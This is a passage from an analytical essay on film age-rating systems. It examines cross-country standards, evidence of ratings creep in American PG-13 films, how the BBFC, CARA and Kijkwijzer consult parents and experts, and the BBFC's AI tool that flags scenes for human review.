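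For offence and suitability, the case for local standards is much stronger. Parents use a rating to predict what they would think of a film themselves, and a rating based on a foreign standard is a poor guide if their values differ. A compromise may suit nobody. If countries A and B agreed to weigh violence and sex equally, films X and Y would both score 5, so a common board would have to restrict both or neither. Either way, each country would get the wrong result for one film by its own standard. An AI developer that applies one content policy worldwide also has to choose a set of weights, even if it never writes them down.

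According to the Irish Examiner's *Why Euro film ratings 'won't match up'*, the director of Britain's ratings board, the BBFC, opposed harmonising film ratings across Europe. EU Kids Online reports that Britain had also rejected a uniform system for different media, arguing that viewers relate to content differently on different platforms. A national board has an interest in defending national standards, though the argument may still be right.

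Local standards have a weakness too, because people in the same country disagree. A religious family in Stockholm may have more in common with one in Singapore than with its neighbours, and a Swedish rating that gives sex little weight won't help that family much. Detailed descriptors would help more than a different age limit, because the family could decide for itself how much each kind of content matters.

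Countries can also share part of a rating system and decide the rest themselves. PEGI gives a game one rating, but each country decides what legal force that rating has. When Dogruel and Joeckel wrote, the rating was mandatory in France and the Netherlands and voluntary in Denmark and Italy. Portugal changed two of the ages, using 4 and 6 in place of 3 and 7. The boards that use the IARC questionnaire for apps share only the description of the content.

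When countries have different values, the best arrangement seems to be to share a description of each film and let each country weigh it. If raters in two countries agree that a film scores 8 for violence and 2 for sex, and disagree only about how much each score should count, they don't need to score it twice. Descriptions also depend on values, though. Swedes and Americans can easily agree on how many people die in a film, but they may not agree on whether a kiss is sexual content.

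## Do ratings grow more lenient over time?

Over the years, a rating board can come to allow stronger content within the same age category, which researchers call ratings creep. In 1982, an American 13-year-old needed an adult to see *48 Hours*, which CARA had rated R. In 2000, a 13-year-old could see *Mission: Impossible 2* without an adult because it was rated PG-13, although Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Under MPAA's Rating System, PG-13 Movies Contain Increasingly Violent Content* (2010) describes its violence as more explicit than that of *48 Hours*.

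Almost all of the research concerns American films. It shows fairly convincingly that PG-13 films became more violent, but less convincingly that CARA relaxed its standard. Whether relaxing it would have been wrong depends on what parents thought, which few of the studies measured.

### More violence in PG-13

Thompson, of the Harvard School of Public Health, and Yokota, a former researcher there, published the best-known study in 2004. They compared CARA's ratings of 1,906 films from 1992 to 2003 with content scores from two companies, Screen It and Kids-in-Mind. According to Harvard Gazette's *Study finds 'ratings creep'*, violence rose in films rated PG and PG-13, sexual content rose in PG, PG-13 and R, and profanity rose in PG-13 and R. Thompson and Yokota inferred that CARA had become more lenient.

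Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer (2010), in *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*, covered a much longer period and coded the films themselves. They sampled 855 films, half of the 30 top-grossing films of each year from 1950 to 2006. They defined violence as one character intentionally inflicting pain or harm on another, or evidence that a character intended to. Both violence and sex became more explicit after the ratings began in 1968. Explicit sex stayed in R-rated films, but violence spread into PG-13, and the PG-13 films of 2001–2006 were significantly more violent than the R-rated films of 1977–1984.

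Leone and Barowski (2011) compared 45 PG-13 films from 1988, 1997 and 2006. They recorded each incident of violence, sexual content, nudity, adult language and substance abuse, and only violence rose significantly, according to Newswise's *New Research Reveals PG-13 Movies are Becoming More Violent*. The sample was small, though. If it had 15 films from each year, it could reliably detect a rise in swearing only of about one standard deviation (roughly the usual spread between films) or more. Leone also said that "today's PG-13 movie was yesterday's R movie", but a study of only PG-13 films can't establish that.

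The studies therefore agree about violence but not about sex. Thompson and Yokota had by far the largest sample, so they could detect smaller changes, and they looked beyond the biggest hits. But they relied on scores that other people had produced over a decade, and those people may have changed how they scored.

Research on gun violence supports the same conclusion. Romer, Jamieson and Jamieson (2017), in *The Continuing Rise of Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies, 1985 to 2015*, updated an earlier count of shootings in top-grossing films. They divided each film into five-minute segments and counted those in which somebody fires a weapon and hits another person. The Columbian reports that the number of these segments in PG-13 films rose from 1 an hour in 1985 to 2.63 an hour in 2015, out of a possible 12. The earlier study, by Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues, had found that PG-13 films since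 2009 contained at least as much violence as R-rated ones. Gun violence hadn't generally increased in the other categories, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center noted a slight fall in G and PG films.

This method measures how often shootings occur but not how intense they are. A segment with one shot counts the same as one with a massacre, and the blasters in *Star Wars* count as guns. Romer, Jamieson and Jamieson point out that PG-13 films increasingly leave out blood and suffering. The head of CARA told a journalist that violence by comic-book heroes was "less realistic", and under CARA's wording, PG-13 films should not contain violence that is both realistic and either extreme or persistent. A film could therefore contain far more shooting than earlier PG-13 films and still meet the same criterion.

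More recently, Fotouhi, Tohidi and colleagues studied dialogue rather than images, searching 166,534 films from 1970 to 2020 for verbs such as "kill" and "murder". They counted statements like "she killed him" but excluded questions and denials, according to the Computational Social Science Lab. Violent language increased, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *New Study Finds That Violent Language in Films Has Increased*. This is evidence that films changed, but it can't show that any board's ratings did.

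*A Content Analysis of the MPAA Rating System and its Evolution* (Perez, 2015), an undergraduate thesis, compared PG-13 and R-rated films from 1984, 1994, 2004 and 2014. It found slight increases in a few kinds of content but "no hard evidence" that ratings had grown more lenient. This hardly outweighs several studies that found more violence by different methods.

### The Santa Clause and its sequel

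Thompson illustrated the Harvard findings with two Christmas comedies. According to Esensten in *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*, CARA rated *The Santa Clause* PG in 1994 and *The Santa Clause 2* G in 2002, although the study found more violence and sex in the second film. If so, CARA seems to have become more lenient.

In *Ratings Creep?*, a film critic who writes as SDG disputes that the sequel has stronger content than the original. The sequel has some slapstick fighting, but in the original Santa falls off a roof and apparently dies. The original also has mild swearing, a few risqué jokes and a bitter divorce, any of which might upset a child or a parent more than a struggle over a flying sleigh. SDG also objects to scores that treat all violence alike, arguing that a hero beheading an orc in a fantasy is hardly equivalent to terrorists beheading a hostage.

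SDG is right that the two comedies prove little. A film can get a PG for its language or theme, so a G for a sequel with more slapstick needn't be inconsistent. But SDG's comparison also depends on values, because SDG treats divorce as a reason for caution. Adding up violence, swearing and family breakdown requires weights, and no set of weights is neutral. A researcher can avoid some of this problem by reporting each kind of content separately, as Thompson and Yokota did for the trends, but would still have to decide how much a pratfall counts relative to a murder when scoring violence.

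Their results also don't depend on one pair of films. SDG's more damaging point is that Screen It's writers acknowledged recording religious profanity more scrupulously after readers complained. If scorers record more of the swearing they hear in 2003 than they did in 1994, profanity will seem to rise even if films stay the same. The same could be true of violence, but that wouldn't explain why Nalkur and colleagues, who didn't use those scores, also found more violence.

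### Did the boundary move?

Even perfect scores would leave a problem, because the average content of a category can rise without any change in the board's standard. Suppose CARA gives an R to any film that scores above 5 for violence, and compare two ways in which the films in each category could change:

| | PG-13 films | Average | R films | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2, 4 | 3 | 6, 8, 10 | 8 |
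| CARA moves the boundary to 7 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 8, 10 | 9 |
| Studios make more violent films | 3, 5 | 4 | 8, 9, 10 | 9 |

Both averages rise by one point in the second and third rows. In the second row CARA has become more lenient, and in the third it applies the same standard to stronger films. Nalkur and colleagues found more violence in both PG-13 and R-rated films, which fits either explanation. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check whether later films near the boundary got a different rating from earlier films with the same score.

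The comparison between recent PG-13 films and older R-rated ones comes closer to such a test, but it has two weaknesses. Some films are rated R for sex or language and may contain hardly any violence, which lowers the R category's average level of violence. Also, CARA had no PG-13 rating until 1984, so it had to give an R to any film that was too strong for PG. Some of those films would probably have been rated PG-13 if that rating had existed.

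Some ratings have clearly become stricter. SDG notes that in the 1980s *Big* and *Eight Men Out* got a PG despite using the harshest sexual expletive, as did *The Goonies* with a drug reference. Under CARA's present rules, all three would start at or near PG-13. When Zeffirelli's *Romeo and Juliet* returned to cinemas, its rating rose from G to PG, and *Psycho* went from the equivalent of a PG to an R. Smoking became a factor in ratings in 2007, according to MPAA. In *The MPAA*, Minow said in 2013 that G had "all but disappeared" from cinemas apart from one or two animated films a year. This could mean CARA had become stricter about G or studios no longer wanted the rating.

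CARA therefore hasn't become more lenient about everything. It has tightened mostly where it has a fairly definite rule, such as on sexual expletives and drug use, while the best evidence of creep concerns violence, for which it has no such rule. The rules may not explain this difference, since parents also worry less about violence than about sex. But a standard like "extreme" can shift more easily than a limit of one expletive without anyone deciding to change it.

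### Why a standard might slip

Raters may get used to strong content, since they watch far more films than other parents do. *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies* (Romer, Jamieson and colleagues, 2014) tested how quickly parents' judgments change. In the study, 1,000 parents watched six short scenes in random order and gave the youngest suitable age for each film. Over a few minutes of viewing, the average answer fell from 16.9 to 13.9 for violence and from 17.2 to 14.0 for sex. Some of this drop may have come from parents who started with a cautious answer and adjusted it once they knew what the other scenes were like, rather than from desensitization.

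A second experiment made it seem less likely that parents were becoming desensitized. In *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies*, Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) showed 610 parents four 90-second scenes of gun violence without blood or visible suffering. Half of the parents saw characters with a good reason to shoot, and the other half saw characters with less reason. The large fall in the acceptable age from the first experiment didn't recur, and the parents became more upset as they watched. They were more lenient when they thought the shooting was justified. A fairly permissive parent would have accepted the justified scenes for viewers aged about 15 and the others for viewers aged about 16.

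Parents who had been to the cinema more often were also more lenient. For each additional film they had seen in the previous month, the age they considered acceptable was about two months lower. Watching films may have changed their standards, or lenient people may enjoy more films. CARA could investigate this by checking whether its raters' first, silent ballots become more lenient the longer they serve.

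Habituation alone doesn't explain why ratings grew more lenient toward violence but not sex, because the 2014 experiment found about the same effect for both. It might still contribute to the difference if raters see much more violence than sex in films near the PG-13 boundary.

Precedent could make ratings more lenient even if raters never got used to offensive content. Minow thought she saw this happen in 2002, when *About a Boy*, a PG-13 comedy, used the harshest expletive twice. She thought the limit had just moved from one use to two, and that standards slip in such steps. SDG replies that *Adventures in Babysitting* had also used it twice and received a PG-13 in 1987. The limit therefore seems to have been applied inconsistently rather than steadily loosened.

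The mechanism is still plausible for violence. Suppose films that score above 6 should get an R, and raters make equally many mistakes in both directions. If they wrongly give a lower rating to a film that scores 6.4, the next producer can cite it on appeal. If they wrongly give an R to a film that scores 5.6, its producer can appeal or trim it, and nobody else has a reason to cite the decision. Lenient mistakes are therefore more likely to remain as precedents, and the limit can rise even if the raters are unbiased. CARA partly guards against this by warning its Appeals Board that parents' values may have changed since earlier ratings.

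Studios also have good reasons to get as close to a rating's limits as they can. PG-13 films earn more than half of the revenue of the top-grossing films. Thompson and Yokota found that PG-13 and R-rated films with a descriptor for violence alone earned significantly more than other films with those ratings. Piepenburg argues in *Not Yet Rated* that the industry has too little incentive to regulate itself when ratings affect box-office success. A studio that wants a PG-13 can remove the blood and keep the gunfight, so the number of shootings can rise even if raters don't become more lenient. Even a strict limit can encourage film-makers to go right up to it. SDG observes that the rule on expletives invites them to include exactly one, where it will have the most effect.

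### Erosion or changing opinion?

The industry's main defence is that the public changed. Jack Valenti, who created the ratings, called the Harvard study "deeply flawed" because it assumed that society had the same "acceptability bar" as 15 years earlier. His example was *Midnight Cowboy*, a 1969 film that won the Oscar for best picture despite its X rating. The film is odd evidence of a change, since the Oscar shows that many people admired it at the time. In 2013 a spokeswoman for the association made the same argument in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Movie ratings growing more lax, researchers find*, saying that ratings should "reflect the standards of American parents, not set them".

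If that is the aim, the amount of violence in PG-13 films can't show by itself whether CARA is failing. The important quantity is the gap between two limits:

gap = strongest violence CARA allows in PG-13 − strongest violence most parents would accept there

Suppose CARA's limit on violence and parents' limit were both 5 in 1988, and CARA's is now 7. If parents' limit is also 7, CARA has correctly followed their opinion. If it is still 5, CARA's standard has eroded. If it is 8, CARA is now too strict, even though it allows more violence than it did in 1988. A count of violent content can at best measure CARA's limit, so it can't distinguish these three cases.

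Researchers who worry about harm can reasonably reject this defence. Nalkur and colleagues judge the ratings by whether they keep children away from violence that could make them more aggressive, and a scene that harms children still does so after most parents have got used to it. A board that rates harm, such as Kijkwijzer, would need evidence about children to justify allowing stronger content at the same age. Much of the dispute over creep is therefore about what American ratings are for, which can't be settled by further counts of what films contain.

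Romer and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that parents have become somewhat more accepting of violence in films, but the surveys don't show whether parents' views changed as much as the ratings did. Romer and colleagues' own 2018 result is also hard to use as evidence against CARA. A parent who thinks 15 is the right age has no matching category, because PG-13 is two years too low and R is two years too high.

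General questions about ratings can be misleading. In a 2018 survey of 1,559 parents for the MPAA, almost half said that graphic sex scenes appear too often in PG-13 films. The MPAA says they never appear there. Those parents may have misremembered a film's rating, or they may have a broader idea than the MPAA of what is graphic. Showing parents particular scenes and asking what rating each one deserves would be better.

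Rating old films again would provide much better evidence. A researcher could take films that got an R for violence in 1988, mix them with new ones, and have current raters and a random sample of parents rate them all without knowing the original ratings. If the raters now chose PG-13 for the old films, their standard would have loosened. If the parents chose PG-13 too, the raters would be in line with current opinion, though the ratings may have helped to shape that opinion. If the parents still chose R, the raters would have become too lenient.

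The re-ratings of *Romeo and Juliet* and *Psycho* are no substitute for a blind test, because the raters presumably knew which famous films they were watching and distributors chose which films to resubmit. Even in a blind test, dated special effects could make an old film seem milder than it did in 1988, so little-known films with few effects would work best. *Have LEGO Products Become More Violent?* used a similar design for toys, with survey respondents judging catalogue pages from different decades on one scale.

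A fixed content scale would help with the other half of the problem. One team could code films from every decade in random order, using the same written definitions. If the coders became less sensitive as they worked, the random order would spread the effect across all the decades instead of making the recent films look milder. This would establish how far CARA's limit had moved, but not where parents' limit was in 1988. Nobody can go back and ask them, so a board that wants to make the comparison in twenty years has to show parents a fixed set of scenes now and keep their answers.

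## How do boards find out that their standards need changing?

The BBFC seems to come closest to keeping such a record. Every four to five years it shows films and clips to people across the UK, asks how it should rate them, and revises its guidelines. CARA has asked parents to rate written descriptions of invented films. Kijkwijzer leaves most revisions to academics. Boards learn different things from these methods, and any of them can mislead a board.

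### What the British public changed

The BBFC consulted 12,000 people in 2023 for its current guidelines. According to the BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences*, the research agency We Are Family combined an online survey with focus groups, film screenings and viewing parties for teenagers. It tested scenes of sexual violence in a separate online community so people could speak more openly. The material included 33 feature films, 28 trailers and 151 clips.

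The board's chief executive, Austin (2024), in *Changing with the times*, explains that the board was particularly interested in borderline material, such as a scene that could be a 15 or an 18. It wanted to know which rating people would choose and why. The results changed the guidelines in both directions:

| Subject | Change |
|---|---|
| Sex at the border of 12A and 15 | Stricter on long, detailed or rough scenes and on nudity |
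| Violence | Stricter on borderline scenes that are intense, bloody or distressing |
| Misogynistic and sexual insults | Stricter, with some words moving from PG to 12A |
| Sexual references at the border of 15 and 18 | Looser, especially in comedy |
| Cannabis at 12A | Looser if the scene is brief and doesn't glamorise the drug |
| Solvent misuse | Looser |
| Trailers | Looser, with a single strong swear word sometimes allowed at 12A |

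Austin calls the changes relatively minimal, but they can decide a film's rating. Muir (2024) reports in *Film censor gets tougher on sex and violence age ratings* that *Bob Marley: One Love* got a 12A under the new approach to cannabis and would previously have been a 15. The article appeared in March 2024 and the guidelines took effect in May, so the board must have started applying the findings before it formally adopted them.

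The previous consultation, in 2018, included 10,091 interviews and 32 two-hour focus groups (BBFC, 2019). Interviewers showed film viewers a list of 62 recent films and asked whether they agreed with the ratings of those they had seen. Among adults, 92% mainly or totally agreed. The most disputed rating was the 15 given to the animated comedy *Sausage Party*, but only 7% of the 310 respondents who had seen it disagreed, and nearly all of them wanted a higher rating.

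The 92% leaves out the viewers, on average one in five, who couldn't remember a film well enough or didn't feel able to judge its rating. If they are counted, about 74% of viewers agreed. The question also included the board's rating instead of asking people to choose one, which probably raised agreement.

The focus groups were more useful for revising the guidelines. A fantasy or historical setting made other violence easier to watch but did little to make a rape scene less disturbing, and the researchers concluded that sexual violence needed its own heading. Participants also disliked the guidelines' vague wording. One mother asked, "what is moderate?" Stevens found the same problem in the Australian scale.

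### Studies of a single subject

A general consultation can't cover some subjects in enough depth. The BBFC's *Research* lists separate studies going back to 2002, on subjects from television wrestling to domestic abuse.

In 2021 the BBFC published a study of racism and other discrimination. Seventy people watched clips and answered questions online over two weeks, and 20 gave longer interviews. The study included more people from minority groups than a representative sample would, to hear from those whom discrimination affects most directly. The board became stricter about the most offensive racial slur. A work that uses it in a modern setting should now get at least a 12A unless the work has very clear educational value. The board also decided that a documentary's educational value could justify a lower rating. Participants didn't think older films necessarily needed higher ratings for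 outdated language, but they wanted a warning.

The BBFC (2025) ran a larger study of sexualised content in anime, a style of animation from Japan. Ten focus groups with 68 people in total rated clips and explained their choices, and then 2,001 people rated clips in a national survey. The groups included fans and people who didn't watch anime, because fans know its conventions and may find less in it to object to. The strongest reason for a higher rating in borderline cases was a character abusing a position of authority, such as a teacher, cited by 86%. Childlike characters came next, at 82%. For 47%, humour or fantasy softened sexual material.

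The survey's respondents rated nine of the ten clips in line with the board. The press release also describes this as "nine out of ten cases", which readers could easily mistake for 90% of people agreeing. It is still a good result. If every clip had been on the border between two ratings and the public had chosen between them by coin toss, it would have matched the board on at least nine clips only about 1% of the time. The board could learn most from the clip on which they differed, but the press release doesn't identify it.

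### Sixteen films that don't exist

In a vignette survey, people judge short descriptions whose details the researchers vary systematically. CARA commissioned one from PSB Insights in 2022. The Motion Picture Association reports that 1,500 parents of children aged 5 to 16 each read descriptions of 16 invented films and placed them on a scale from 1 to 100, divided into the ratings from G to NC-17. One description featured a superhero film with several bloodless sword or knife fights, one use of the "F-word" and a brief sex scene without nudity.

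The advantage of inventing films is that the details no longer come in the usual bundles. Suppose parents gave these average scores to four films that are otherwise identical:

| | One F-word | Five F-words |
|---|---|---|
| Bloodless sword fight | 42 | 50 |
| Bloody shooting | 60 | 68 |

Four extra expletives add 8 points whichever kind of violence the film contains, and the bloodier violence adds 18 points however much swearing there is. In real films, strong language and strong violence often appear together. A researcher who had only the films that scored 42 and 68 couldn't tell how much of the 26-point difference came from the swearing.

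The same design can show whether two kinds of content make each other worse. If the violent film with five expletives had scored 80 instead of 68, the extra swearing would have added 20 points to that film's score but only 8 to the milder one's. Kijkwijzer's rule of taking the highest age among its subjects assumes that they don't interact in this way. A vignette survey could check whether parents' judgments fit that assumption.

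CARA's survey varied the genre, language and sex, as well as the type of violence, how often it occurred, how much of it the film showed and whether it was racially motivated. These options allow over 60,000 combinations, more than any parent could rate, so PSB Insights used the parents' 24,000 ratings to estimate the effect of each detail. For example, parents were more tolerant of knife and sword violence than of other kinds, but much less tolerant once it became frequent.

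Genre made little difference to parents' answers, although they were slightly more lenient towards superhero films. CARA's head has described comic-book violence as "less realistic", a distinction these answers support only weakly. But parents who read the word "superhero" don't see the costumes or special effects, which might matter more than the label.

### Five expletives or one?

The survey's most awkward result for CARA concerns its best-known rule, which requires an R for a second use of the F-word unless two-thirds of the raters vote otherwise. Parents split evenly between PG-13 and R when a film used the word five times. CARA's guide to descriptors is slightly more flexible than the written rule, saying that a PG-13 film may contain one use and, "although not the norm, possibly one or two more".

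CARA says that it follows the majority of parents, but the survey evidence conflicts on whether its limit does so. If parents are evenly split at five uses, most would presumably accept two or three at PG-13, which suggests that the limit is too low. But when parents in the same survey were asked directly how appropriate various kinds of content were for a PG-13 film, about six in ten considered the F-word inappropriate. The surveys that Fithian cited when he defended the rule also supported a strict limit.

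The two answers are compatible if parents dislike the word in principle but wouldn't give a whole film an R for a few uses of it. The vignettes are better evidence of where to set a numerical limit, because the direct question didn't mention a number. They still don't justify raising the limit to five, because the estimate is for a film with no other notable content and the descriptions, unlike the rule, didn't distinguish a shout of pain from a sexual remark. CARA should test the limit again with real scenes that contain two, three and five uses.

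CARA has changed its treatment of another word without changing the general rule. According to NBC Los Angeles, CARA once treated a compound expletive beginning with "mother" as sexual, so a single use meant an R. McMahon, CARA's chair, said people now use the word more often as a simple expletive, so a PG-13 film may contain it once. This seems a sensible way to keep up with the language, but a producer who had only the written rule couldn't have known about the change.

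### When academics revise the questionnaire

Kijkwijzer rates possible harm, so its revisions depend more on experts than on public opinion. Its academic advisers developed the version that NICAM introduced in March 2007, the fourth since the system began in 2001. NICAM announced that coders would now classify misogyny as a form of discrimination. They would also rate music videos with a separate method, because the questions designed for films and television had worked poorly on them, especially for sexual acts. A survey of parents might have revealed concern about music videos, but probably wouldn't have shown that the questionnaire was the problem.

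According to Mulder and colleagues, a change to NICAM's criteria can begin with the academics, NICAM's own staff, or an advisory committee that includes parents and teachers. From 2015 to 2018 the academics gave eleven pieces of advice on the criteria. In 2018, for example, they prompted changes that took account of how television series for young people portray suicide and of the effect of showing injured animals. The British public also became more worried about suicide and self-harm, which ranked as its second-greatest concern in the BBFC's 2023 consultation, so expert advice and public consultation can lead a board to the same subject.

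New age categories are harder to justify by expertise alone. A government commission had recommended adding an age category of 9, and the Dutch cabinet agreed. In *Increase in confidence and use of the Kijkwijzer*, NICAM promised to investigate whether the category would work in practice and could be supported by science. In another notice, NICAM expressed reservations about the commission's suggestion that Kijkwijzer also advise on suitability, not just harm. NICAM adopted the new category but still doesn't rate suitability.

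In 2017 the academics considered how the questionnaire could produce ratings of 12, 15 and 18. NICAM instead kept 12 and 16 and added 14 and 18 in January 2020. The best available account of its reasons is the fan-edited Rating System Wiki, which quotes NICAM as wanting ages "more in line with [viewers'] experience of audiovisual media". That is a good reason to offer a finer scale, since a film slightly too strong for a 12 can now be rated 14 instead of 16, but it concerns what viewers find useful. Researchers would struggle to show that a scene harms 13-year-olds but not 14-year-olds, so the exact ages must rest partly on judgment.

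The experts can notice harm that parents miss, but their conclusions may not be tested by anyone outside the system. At the end of 2019 the academics confirmed that the questionnaire was valid, and Mulder and colleagues accepted this as evidence of its validity. But the academics had helped to design the questionnaire and had just revised it, so they were judging their own work. A stronger test would compare Kijkwijzer's ratings with children's reactions to the films.

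### Who gets asked

The BBFC's 2018 consultation got very different answers from different groups. It interviewed separate samples of the general public, film viewers, teenagers, and people who used the BBFC's website or app. Among adult film viewers, 64% totally agreed with the ratings of all the films they had seen, compared with 25% of website visitors. The visitors had chosen to take part and were mostly young men, many of them film enthusiasts or professionals. One in five visitors who had seen the thriller *Red Sparrow* disagreed with its 15 rating, and all who disagreed wanted a higher one, although it caused little controversy among ordinary viewers.

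Adults who disagreed with a 15 rating mostly thought it too low. Among teenagers, 32% disagreed with the 15s they had seen, and 27% thought the films suitable for younger viewers. The BBFC suggests that many of these teenagers were under 15 and were defending what they already watched. That may be true, but parents also have an interest in the rating, because a strict one makes it easier to say no to their children. If the board had given teenagers' views as much weight as parents', it would have had less reason to tighten its standards.

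A change in the sample can also look like a change in opinion. People who practised a religion were more likely to think ratings too low, and their share of the film viewers fell from 29% in 2013 to 16% in 2018, while total agreement with the ratings rose from 57% to 64%. If religious viewers were 20 points less likely to agree totally, their smaller share would account for nearly three of those seven points without anyone changing their mind. The BBFC acknowledged that the smaller share of religious viewers might have made overall attitudes more liberal.

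Interviewing more people doesn't make a sample representative. A random sample of 12,000 would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but a sample of that size with too many anxious parents or film enthusiasts would still misrepresent the public's views. The 2021 study of discrimination had only 70 participants and was intentionally unrepresentative. That was a reasonable way to learn how a slur affects the people it targets, who could easily be outnumbered in a survey of the general public, but it couldn't show what most British parents would accept.

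### Clips and whole films

People may rate a clip differently from the same scene within its film. In one of the 2018 focus groups, participants watched a clip from *The Pass* in which a white soldier seemed to be racially abusing a black soldier by blacking up his own face. The mood lightened when the black soldier whitened his face in response, and people began to see a shared joke. If the clip had ended half a minute earlier, they would probably have judged it more harshly.

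*Minions* shows the opposite problem. The film is rated U and has a brief scene in which the characters mimic a hanging. Among viewers of the whole film, most parents and all the children didn't mention the scene until the researchers brought it up, and then they dismissed it as fantasy. Everyone would have noticed it in a clip of the hanging alone. This suggests that clips exaggerate how much a short scene matters to an audience. It doesn't prove that the scene is harmless, because a child could copy something that a parent barely noticed.

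The BBFC partly dealt with this by sending each focus group three or four whole films in advance. When it showed clips from other films, the moderator explained the story where possible. The explanation helps, but it can also influence participants' answers. A moderator who says "He is a villain and the film condemns him" is giving one interpretation, and viewers of the whole film might disagree with it.

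The board also chose mainly films and clips that it had struggled to classify. This is the right choice for deciding where a boundary should be, since clear cases don't need a focus group. But people may become more cautious when they see one disturbing scene after another and have to choose a rating for other people's children. Austin reports that participants in 2023 "regularly erred on the side of caution" over borderline violence. The parents in Romer and colleagues' 2014 experiment instead became more lenient from scene to scene, so researchers should at least vary the order.

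Changing the material between consultations makes trends uncertain too. In 2013, 18 films drew disagreement from at least 2% of adult viewers, compared with eight in 2018. The BBFC tried to match the two lists, but the later films may have been easier to rate. It could avoid this problem with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people rate again at intervals. For example, it could include the same 20 clips in every consultation and choose the rest to suit new problems.

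### Can a board learn that it is wrong?

The BBFC pays for research into whether the public approves of it, and uses the results to promote its ratings. Advanced Television's *Survey* (2025) reports that 73% of British parents with a streaming subscription trust the board's ratings more than any alternative. The board released this finding while Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, was preparing to publish research on how services protect audiences. The board wants every streaming service to use its ratings, so it has an interest in favourable answers.

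The headline figures are certainly favourable, in Britain and in the United States:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BBFC, 2018 | Parents who watch films | 83% trust the ratings all or most of the time |
| BBFC, 2023 | Parents and caregivers | 90% trust them all or most of the time |
| BBFC, 2023 | Parents and caregivers | 87% agree with them all or most of the time |
| BBFC, 2025 | People aged 16 and over who recognise them | 87% trust them all or most of the time |
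| CARA, 2022 | Parents | 84% find the ratings accurate |

The American figure comes from Deseret News (2025). Few of these answers could tell a board which standard to change.

Trust and agreement were almost equal in Britain, but there was a wide gap between them among Dutch parents. This may be because the BBFC consults the public and considers suitability, while Kijkwijzer rates only harm. The questions and the countries also differ, so the comparison is weak evidence that consultation works.

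Critics doubt that the consultations could ever produce bad news. The film critic David Flint complained in *The BBFC Doesn't Know What It Is Doing* (Desperate Living, 2024) that the board had announced its new guidelines without publishing the full research, leaving readers with only a press release. Austin wrote three months later that the full report was online. A reader who said he had taken the survey commented under Flint's article that he could answer "far too much violence", "a little too much" or "not sure", but couldn't say that the amount was fine. One anonymous comment proves little, but if the question was worded that way, any demand it found for stricter ratings would be worthless as evidence. The best protection against such accusations is to publish the questionnaires, as the BBFC did with its 2019 report.

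Flint also objects to changing standards in response to opinion polls, because newspapers can frighten the public about almost anything. This is a good objection when the board claims to prevent harm. Skinner, in *The BBFC Are Using Flawed Research to Reaffirm Their Policies*, raises it against an earlier study in which the polling firm Ipsos MORI asked people about potentially harmful films. He argues that the board presented the respondents' opinions as support for its existing policy without investigating how the films affect viewers. But the objection is much weaker for questions of offence and suitability, such as whether parents mind their children hearing "bitch" in a PG film.

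*Ratings Rumbles* (2024) asked whether the BBFC needed to tighten its guidelines. The board's best reply to these critics is that people in the same consultation also found its policy on solvents too cautious, and it relaxed that policy. CARA's survey likewise produced a result that doesn't fit CARA's rule. Research that a board commissions can therefore show that the board is wrong, at least about the questions it chooses to ask.

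Boards may not treat unwelcome and welcome results alike. The BBFC sought expert support before it relaxed its policy on solvents, but Austin mentions no such check before the board became stricter on violence or sex. If a board needs two kinds of evidence to loosen a standard and only one to tighten it, its ratings will tend to become stricter even if opinion moves equally often in both directions. The anime study led the BBFC to make five commitments, three of which were to continue what it was already doing. That may be the correct response to nine matches out of ten, but Anime Corner's *BBFC Publishes Research on Sexual Content in Anime* noted that the press release didn't make the questions or the mix of respondents clear.

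A board could make its research more convincing by deciding in advance what would count as a failure. Before showing parents a clip it had rated 15, for example, the BBFC could announce that it would review the rating if more than half of them chose 18, or if more than half chose 12A. Parents would rate the clip without knowing the board's decision, and the board would publish the share who chose each rating for every clip, including those that failed this test.

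## Can software apply a board's standards?

Rating a film means noting what is in it and then turning those observations into an age rating. Kijkwijzer already uses software for the second step. Britain's BBFC now uses AI for part of the first. Researchers have also tested whether a language model can do both steps at once from a film's subtitles alone.

### Finding the scenes

When HBO Max launched in Britain on 26 March 2026, its whole catalogue had BBFC ratings. Roseveare (2026), in *BBFC deploys AI tool to classify HBO Max library*, reports that this was the first time the BBFC had developed and used an AI tool to help classify content for British audiences. The tool flags possible issues, such as violence, nudity or bad language, for review by the BBFC's compliance officers, who still decide the age rating and content advice.

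The BBFC says that rating the catalogue took six months with AI, and estimates that its officers would have needed about 1,570 working days without it. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is calendar time and the second is labour. Six months contain about 125 working days, so 13 officers working full time could have rated the catalogue in six months without AI. Calculating the saving would require knowing how many days the officers actually spent.

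The BBFC's accounts don't give an error rate either. They mention tests against its main content issues but not their results. The closest it has come was in June 2023, when it announced that a prototype built with Amazon's cloud-computing business had identified content issues with 80% accuracy in early tests and might cut the time needed by 60%. It didn't explain what the 80% measured. If four-fifths of the test clips contained nothing of concern, a tool that never flagged anything would also have scored 80%. The BBFC hasn't made clear how closely the 2026 tool resembles this prototype.

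The BBFC's *Harnessing 110 years of insights*, a conference talk from November 2023, describes how the prototype worked. Developers trained the prototype on material from over 1,600 films in which officers had marked each issue. It cut a film into clips of about 30 seconds and analysed the picture, the sound and a transcript of the dialogue. For each clip, it predicted the strength of six issues: violence, threat and horror, injury detail, sex and nudity, discrimination, and sexual violence. A separate step compared the transcript with a list of swear words.

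The presenters demonstrated the software on the horror film *Significant Other*. It correctly identified strong violence in a scene where a woman throws a man off a cliff. But it also rated a clip of somebody poking a stick into goo as very strong violence, perhaps because a bird screams at the same time.

An officer can dismiss a false alarm like that in seconds. A missed scene is more serious if officers watch only what the tool flags, because then nobody sees it. It is unclear from the BBFC's accounts of the HBO Max project whether officers also watched the rest. The BBFC could measure this risk by having officers watch a random sample of titles in full, without the flags, and counting the scenes the tool missed.

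The prototype was good at recognising harmless clips and extreme violence, but poor at distinguishing moderate violence from strong violence. That distinction is roughly the border between 12A and 15 in the BBFC's guidelines, and the BBFC gave one of those two ratings to 80% of the cinema films it rated in 2025. The presenters blamed a lack of context. For example, violence in the victim's own home can raise a rating, but a 30-second clip may not show whose home it is. A newer model that can process a whole film might avoid this mistake.

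### One viewing for several countries

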